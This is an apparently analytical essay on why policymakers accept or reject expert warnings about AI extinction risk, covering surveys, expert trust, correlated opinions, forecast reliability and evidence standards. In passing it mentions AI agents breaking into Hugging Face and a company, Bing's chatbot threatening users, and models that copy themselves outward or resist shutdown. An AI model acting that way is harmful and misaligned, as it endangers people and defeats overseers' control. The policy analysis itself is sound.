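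Such stories are hard to check because the people who tell them are describing their own successes. Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees through trusted contacts, who suggested others. This got them access to senior people, but the study has no meaningful response rate, and officials who thought the subject absurd were probably less likely to be asked or to agree. They don't claim that 16 people represent policymakers in general. The interviews also took place about three years before the warnings of 2023, so they record what officials thought when hardly any voters had used a chatbot.

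### Which warnings move the public

Politicians listen to voters as well as experts, and campaigners have tried to find out which messages about AI would make voters act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three each on children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 randomly drawn sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Respondents therefore had to choose between messages, whereas people who rate messages one at a time can call them all important.

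Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, ranking last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction drew modest interest, mainly from the oldest respondents and Trump voters. Since such weapons are one of the main ways AI could cause a catastrophe, the public seems to be put off more by talk of extinction than by talk of catastrophe. For jobs and children, plain statements of risk also worked better than appeals to consensus. An expert's signature may therefore matter less to voters than campaigners assume, although the survey didn't test that directly.

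Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth proceeds, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Research supports each idea, but the survey didn't test them against one another. The team's own example of a successful film, *The Day After*, is a problem for the first reason. The film depicted a nuclear war and was entirely about death, yet it affected American viewers in 1983. The team replies that nuclear war didn't seem abstract because many people then still remembered bombed cities. If so, familiarity with the danger explains viewers' reactions better than fear of death does.

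People can still be concerned about a risk that ranks low. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60% of people worry about losing control of AI. In a June 2025 survey of roughly 10,000 people in five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Levels of concern are therefore similar for all three, but people find some messages more compelling than others when they have to choose. Even the winning theme had a weakness, because people in focus groups who feared for their jobs rarely thought of it as a political matter and often felt it was up to them to retrain.

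The study measured preferences, not behaviour, so it is unknown whether any of the 18 messages would have led anyone to write to Congress. Each theme had only three messages, so wording can also affect the results. One badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. The researchers work for two AI policy groups and a campaign agency and were looking for a message to use, which gave them a reason to want an accurate answer, but they had argued beforehand that extinction was the wrong theme. The survey also took place nine months before the break-in at Hugging Face, which may have made loss of control easier to imagine. Testing the same 18 messages again would show whether it did.

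### From public concern to official action

Trippenbach and colleagues explain how voters might matter by distinguishing issues people care about from issues they merely have opinions on. Most people favour strict rules for AI when polled, but they rank it well below war, climate change or unemployment in importance. When an issue ranks that low, politicians can safely ignore the majority, and lobbyists and officials largely settle the policy among themselves. If the issue becomes more important to voters, legislators have to consider how they will react. The team therefore wants campaigners to talk about AI's effects on jobs and children, hoping the attention will create demand for wider measures, including ones against catastrophe.

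The last step is doubtful because parents who are frightened by what chatbots say to teenagers will probably ask for age limits or better supervision, and a government could provide both without making any advanced system easier to control. It might then consider the AI problem dealt with, much as Kingdon describes officials losing interest once they think they have done enough. The European Union's broad category of "systemic risk" offers some support for the hopeful view, since it came to cover loss of control as well as more immediate harms.

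Officials also have to interpret public concern about AI. The midterm exit poll combined AI with data centres, so a legislator who already fears loss of control can cite it to support a bill on that danger, while a colleague can cite the same figures to support cheaper electricity. Voters can make AI a higher priority, but politicians and their advisers still have a lot of room to decide which danger the voters meant.

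## Is acceptance arbitrary?

Committee jurisdictions, petrol prices and the timing of a European bill have all affected what governments did about AI, though none of them bears on whether AI is dangerous. Critics more often object to the influence of fame. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold, often unsubstantiated claims. They write that acclaimed scientists give such claims considerable legitimacy. If they are right, policymakers may have accepted the warnings because of who gave them.

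We can test whether a policymaker's acceptance of an assessment is arbitrary by imagining that the speaker's fame, or something else with no bearing on the truth, were different while the evidence and arguments stayed the same. If the policymaker would then reject the assessment, the acceptance was arbitrary. Rejection can be arbitrary in the same way.

Whether acceptance is arbitrary can depend on whether it means believing an assessment or acting on it. Belief should follow the evidence, but binding action also depends on what people value. A new president could think AI is as dangerous as his predecessor did but care more about staying ahead of China, and voters may have elected him for that reason. Donald Trump could have defended revoking Biden's executive order on AI on those grounds, but not calling the danger a "hoax", which is a claim about the facts.

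### Similar warnings from different people

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who was little known outside his field, published much the same argument about intermediate goals in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) as Hinton made in 2023. Comparing Omohundro's warning with later ones is the obvious way to look for the effect of fame.

| Who warned | Standing | State of AI | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
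| Omohundro, 2008 | Little known | No program could converse on any subject | Governments seem not to have noticed |
| Hinton, May 2023 | Turing Award winner, leaving Google | OpenAI had just released GPT-4 | Heads of government quoted a statement he had signed |
| Kokotajlo and other insiders, June 2024 | Little known, with inside knowledge | Better chatbots, few capable agents | Little reaction in Congress |
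| Coxon, September 2026 | Little known, with inside knowledge | Agents had broken into a real company | Dozens of members of Congress called for action within three days |

Omohundro and Hinton made similar arguments, but only Hinton reached prime ministers. The evidence had also changed by the time Hinton gave his warning. An official who ignored the argument in 2008 and took it up in 2023 may have been impressed by Hinton, or by GPT-4, which could pass a bar exam. Hinton's warning and GPT-4 came within weeks of each other, so we can't use the dates to separate their effects.

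The insiders are easier to compare. Few voters knew Kokotajlo's name in 2024 or Coxon's in 2026, so fame can't explain why Congress reacted so much more strongly to Coxon. Other possible causes include the break-in at Hugging Face, which was real evidence about AI risk, and the coming election, which was not.

Hinton's Nobel Prize, awarded in October 2024 for work on neural networks that he had begun in the 1980s, raised his standing without adding any evidence about catastrophic risk. Over the next few months, the US government cancelled its AI rules and the UK government delayed the law that Labour had promised. This shows only that extra fame was not enough to win acceptance, because the US presidency also changed hands in those months.

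The review by Bareis and colleagues doesn't settle whether the warnings had support. Their September 2024 search of two academic databases left out preprints, where much of the technical research appears. Some of the papers they criticise assume that AI will become conscious, but Hinton's argument doesn't depend on that assumption. They also say that ties between Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and JD Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy, which is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's manifesto against regulation or Vance's speech in Paris.

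### Good reasons to rely on standing

If prizes went to scientists at random, a policymaker who listened to a laureate would be acting arbitrarily. They mostly go to people who have been right about something difficult, so standing can be evidence. The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out when it is. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree, given that the layperson can't check most of what either of them says. He lists five kinds of evidence:

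1. *Arguments.* A layperson who can't judge a technical claim may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. This is evidence about the experts, not about the subject, and a polished debater can fake it.
2. *Agreement.* Other experts may side with one of the two.
3. *Appraisals.* Other experts may have judged the two experts' competence, for example by awarding degrees and prizes.
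4. *Interests and biases.* Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies that non-profit organisations sponsored, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies sponsored.
5. *Track record.* In 2001 few people could tell whether an astronomer was right to predict a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up. An expert who keeps being right about such things has earned some trust on questions that laypeople can't yet check.

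Goldman thinks track records may be the best of his five kinds of evidence for deciding which expert to trust. Hinton and LeCun both worked on neural networks for decades while most computer scientists doubted them, so both have a good record of judging what networks could learn, but neither has a record of predicting catastrophes. Their prizes are also comparable, apart from Hinton's Nobel. Knowing the experts' interests helps a layperson choose between Hinton and Jensen Huang, who sells chips, more than between Hinton and LeCun.

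An official is therefore not being arbitrary when she meets with Hinton before an unknown blogger. She comes closer to being arbitrary if she believes him over LeCun because he won a Nobel Prize, since the Nobel committee wasn't judging his views on extinction.

Some philosophers doubt that Goldman's project can succeed. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving it up, but agrees with him that laypeople have little hope of settling the technical question themselves. If both points are right, ministers have no reliable way to choose between Hinton and LeCun, and their best course is to look for policies that don't depend on the choice.

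### How much a list of signatures is worth

More than 350 people from the AI field signed the extinction statement of May 2023. Goldman uses the example of a guru to explain why counting supporters can mislead. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand of them add no evidence for his opinion, even though they are right as often as he is.

Suppose an expert would raise the alarm in 80% of cases where a danger is real and in 40% of cases where it isn't. Her warning is twice as likely if the danger is real, so it should double the odds an official gives to the danger being real. If the official started at 10%, he should move to about 18%. A second, equally reliable expert who reaches the same conclusion independently doubles the odds again, to about 31%. But if the second expert only repeats the first, the official should stay at 18%. Goldman shows that the second opinion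 also adds nothing when the copying is only partial, as long as the second expert is just as likely to follow the first when the first is wrong as when she is right.

The same problem affects numerical estimates such as p(doom). Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a group of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, *n* experts are equally accurate, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation *r*. When *r* is 0 their mistakes are unrelated, and when it is 1 they all make the same mistake. If the error of one expert has variance σ², the error of their average has this variance:

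σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*

The average of *m* independent experts would have an error variance of σ² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the group is worth:

*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts count as | 100 experts count as | No group can exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
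| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, adding 90 experts to a group of ten adds about as much information as half of one independent opinion. Nobody knows the correlation for AI researchers, and measuring it would require outcomes to compare with their estimates. It is probably well above zero, because they read the same papers and often share employers and funders. This applies as much to sceptics who work together as to people who fear extinction.

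How much an official learns from experts also depends on which fields they come from. Five experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 count as about 2.3 independent experts. Ten from one such group count as about 2.7, while five from each of two groups whose errors are unrelated count as about 4.5. AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work apart, so an official who has heard from several people in one field would probably learn more from someone in the other than from another person in the same field.

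### What giving up money shows

Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned. A sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity if a pretender would lose more by it than a believer, which is true of his. Shares are of little use to somebody who really expects AI to kill everyone within a few years, but somebody who only wanted attention would have given up money he expected to spend.

Experts who stay in their jobs can also put their reputations at risk. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, quotes the rhetoric scholar Jean Goodwin, who compares an appeal to expert authority to posting a bond. The expert stakes his reputation, which gives citizens some reason to trust what he says. This works poorly for predictions of extinction. If the expert is right, nobody will be left to give him credit, and if he said only that AI *could* kill everyone by a certain date,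 survival past that date won't prove him wrong.

Sincere people can still be mistaken. Goldman points out that interests and biases distort honest opinions too, and people have sold their homes because they expected the world to end on a particular day. Resignations are also a biased sample of opinion within AI companies. These companies employ thousands of people, and the most frightened are the most likely to leave, so a few would probably resign in alarm even if most of their colleagues were calm.

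An insider's resignation is better evidence for his claims if he knows something that outsiders don't. A legislator who met Coxon could ask what he had seen at Anthropic that changed his mind. Other people could check a test result if he described one, but if he only repeated arguments that Hinton had already made in public, his resignation would not strengthen them.

### Whether anyone can justify a probability of extinction

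Hinton calls his own estimate a gut feeling. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that all such estimates are guesses, because forecasters have only three ways to justify a probability and none of them works for this risk.

Forecasters can estimate a probability by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing resembling extinction by AI has happened. They can also derive a probability from a theory. Astronomers can work out how often large asteroids hit Earth from thousands of recorded small impacts, and can calculate how large an impact would have to be to ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory covers technical progress and how governments respond to it. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research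 Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more. The median among "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, was 0.38%. The participants tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

Officials don't agree on what the risk estimates mean either. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself a techno-optimist because her estimate was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that term for an estimate about a thousand times lower.

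Narayanan and Kapoor think that a good track record can't show whose judgement to trust about very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who predict different sets of events. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she greatly overestimates the rarest dangers. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. They conclude that nobody can detect this kind of exaggeration.

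That conclusion is too strong. The numbers are so large because the two forecasters predict different events, most of which aren't rare. A check that uses only rare events needs far fewer of them. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, her estimates are probably too high. If they were right, the chance of that would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The harder problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor also raise, is that no amount of scoring can show whether skill at forecasting other events carries over to forecasting extinction by AI.

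They also list reasons why the estimates may be too high: people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They deliberately leave out reasons why the estimates may be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom.

One reader commented beneath the essay that the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, but they have no past extinctions or tested theory to support that judgement either. Another reader pointed out that a minister needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, and she can't learn that from a probability of doom alone. Neither objection refutes the main argument, and nobody should treat 10% as a measurement.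 But the danger isn't necessarily small just because the number is a guess, and a government that does nothing is also relying on a guess.

### Whether to wait for better evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, fear that officials who insist on strong evidence before regulating will never get it. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in early 2023. Some harms are hard to measure, and there is no past record of a disaster that has never happened before. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. AI companies also pay for much of the research that officials would consult. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more studies.

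Casper and colleagues base their answer on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those produce the missing information. They list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute to study AI.

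One target of Casper and colleagues is a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who ask for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the authors, including a vice president at Meta, had company ties that the article didn't disclose. Readers should have known this, but whether an argument is right doesn't depend on whether the person making it has a financial interest or has given up shares.

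Bommasani and a slightly larger group published a fuller version in *Science* in July 2025, this time listing several authors' company ties. Narayanan was among them. The group acknowledges that tobacco and oil companies misused appeals to evidence. It wants governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about safety, track harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. Casper and colleagues want most of the same things. The two groups differ mainly in emphasis, and neither argues for pausing AI development on present evidence.

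The Bommasani group recommends that officials focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to that already posed by existing tools such as search engines. This is a sensible way to study whether a chatbot helps somebody make a weapon. It is little help with loss of control, because search engines don't resist being switched off and so provide no baseline for comparison.

The argument of Casper and colleagues also has a weakness. They draw on disputes in which delay proved harmful, but calls for more evidence were reasonable in the dispute over nuclear winter. They also list only the biases in AI research that would hide risks, while Narayanan and Kapoor list only those that would inflate them. An official who read only one of the two papers would be sure that the evidence is skewed, but the direction would depend on which paper she read.

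### How the cost of a mistake changes the standard of proof

How much evidence is enough depends partly on the consequences of being wrong. The American philosopher Richard Rudner made this argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one must judge the evidence strong enough. Rudner wanted stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug would kill people.

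Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything. They can report a probability and let other people decide what to do. That would suit most ministers, but it requires a probability scientists can defend, which they don't have for extinction by AI.

Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, applies Rudner's reasoning to institutions. Emergency rooms examine many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is worse. Criminal courts do the reverse and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting more innocent ones. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, quotes her to argue that in public debate about AI, the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it should have to be before people take it seriously.

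Price's main example is a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk with serious discussion of actual risks. He thinks the editors' standard for dismissing the danger was far too low. Anyone who dismisses it has to show more than that catastrophe is unlikely, and even an expert like LeCun would also have to allow for the chance that he is mistaken. Before *Challenger* exploded, NASA managers aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

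Price suggests commercial aviation as a standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight, and he treats this as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone. But he doesn't say what would correspond to a flight. It could be one model, one year or the whole history of AI, and the limit would be far stricter in some cases than in others. Kent asked, in the context of colliders, how small a chance of extinction is acceptable, and officials have still not answered.

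A familiar objection to rules like Price's is "Pascal's mugging". If tiny probabilities of enormous harm count, anyone can block any project by imagining a large enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny and that the people who claim them are not cranks, citing Stuart Russell's distinguished career. His answer therefore depends on estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject and on the standing of the people who make them. Price also used to help run two Cambridge centres that study such risks, but this affects his argument no more than being paid by Meta affects Bommasani's.

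A more serious difficulty is that Price considers only one kind of mistake. Drastic measures would do harm too if AI turns out to be the normal technology that Narayanan and Kapoor describe in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. A simple calculation takes both mistakes into account. If a measure costs *C* and has a chance *e* of preventing a loss *L*, it is worth adopting when the probability *p* of the disaster is high enough:

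*p* > *C* ÷ (*e* × *L*)

The table uses invented costs and a loss of $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output.

| Cost of the measure | Probability needed if it always works | Probability needed if it works one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 10 | Never worth it |

The superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% would both justify the $10 billion measure, even if it usually fails, and neither would justify spending $10 trillion. The disagreement matters only for measures whose costs fall between these amounts. For example, the experts' figure would justify a reliable measure costing $1 trillion, but the superforecasters' would not. People who value preventing extinction at far more than $100 trillion will get lower thresholds, and experts can't make that value choice for them. Price's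 rule is thus a strong argument for testing models and preparing for accidents, but a much weaker one for a global pause, unless somebody can show that the pause would work.

### Procedures that would make acceptance less arbitrary

Governments could commit to a response before they know who will be speaking or what will be in the news, for example by setting thresholds, which Bommasani's group calls "if-then protocols". A government might announce that a developer must suspend any model that the government's own institute finds can copy itself to outside computers in a given share of tests. People who disagree about whether this will ever happen can still agree on the response, and a famous signature would not affect the test result. But a threshold only covers dangers that somebody thought of and can measure. Models with reasonable scores can still misbehave, as Kokotajlo told senators.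 A company can also tune a model to stay just under the threshold, and a government that finds the response too expensive can change the threshold.

Panels could record how many members disagree with each important claim, and why. A minister who read that 31 of 40 scientists supported a sentence about loss of control, and why nine didn't, would know more than she could learn from the UN panel's general notice. But a president who doesn't want to regulate could more easily ignore the majority by quoting the nine. The count could also mislead if most of the 31 learned their views from the same people.

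Organisers could select experts more openly by accepting nominations from anyone, publishing candidates' financial interests and explaining each choice. They could also draw on research communities that rarely work together. These steps would make it harder for a minister to pick advisers who already agree with him. But many of the people who know most about advanced AI have worked for the companies that build it, and disclosure doesn't make them independent. Somebody would also have to decide which communities to include. Even a careful selection may not satisfy a government that dislikes the panel, as the American objections to the UN's panel showed.

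Finally, officials could ask experts for forecasts that others can score within a few years, and give more weight to experts who score well. Narayanan and Kapoor support this for nearer questions, such as how AI will affect jobs or how much armed forces will spend on it. It would reward people for being right, whether or not they were well known. But good scores on such questions may be little evidence that someone can forecast extinction. For questions that will take decades to resolve, organisers can reward forecasters for predicting one another's answers, a method that worked well in a study of Covid-19 policies. But with so little evidence about extinction, forecasters might start from the medians of the last tournament, and their agreement would be no better evidence than that of the guru's followers.
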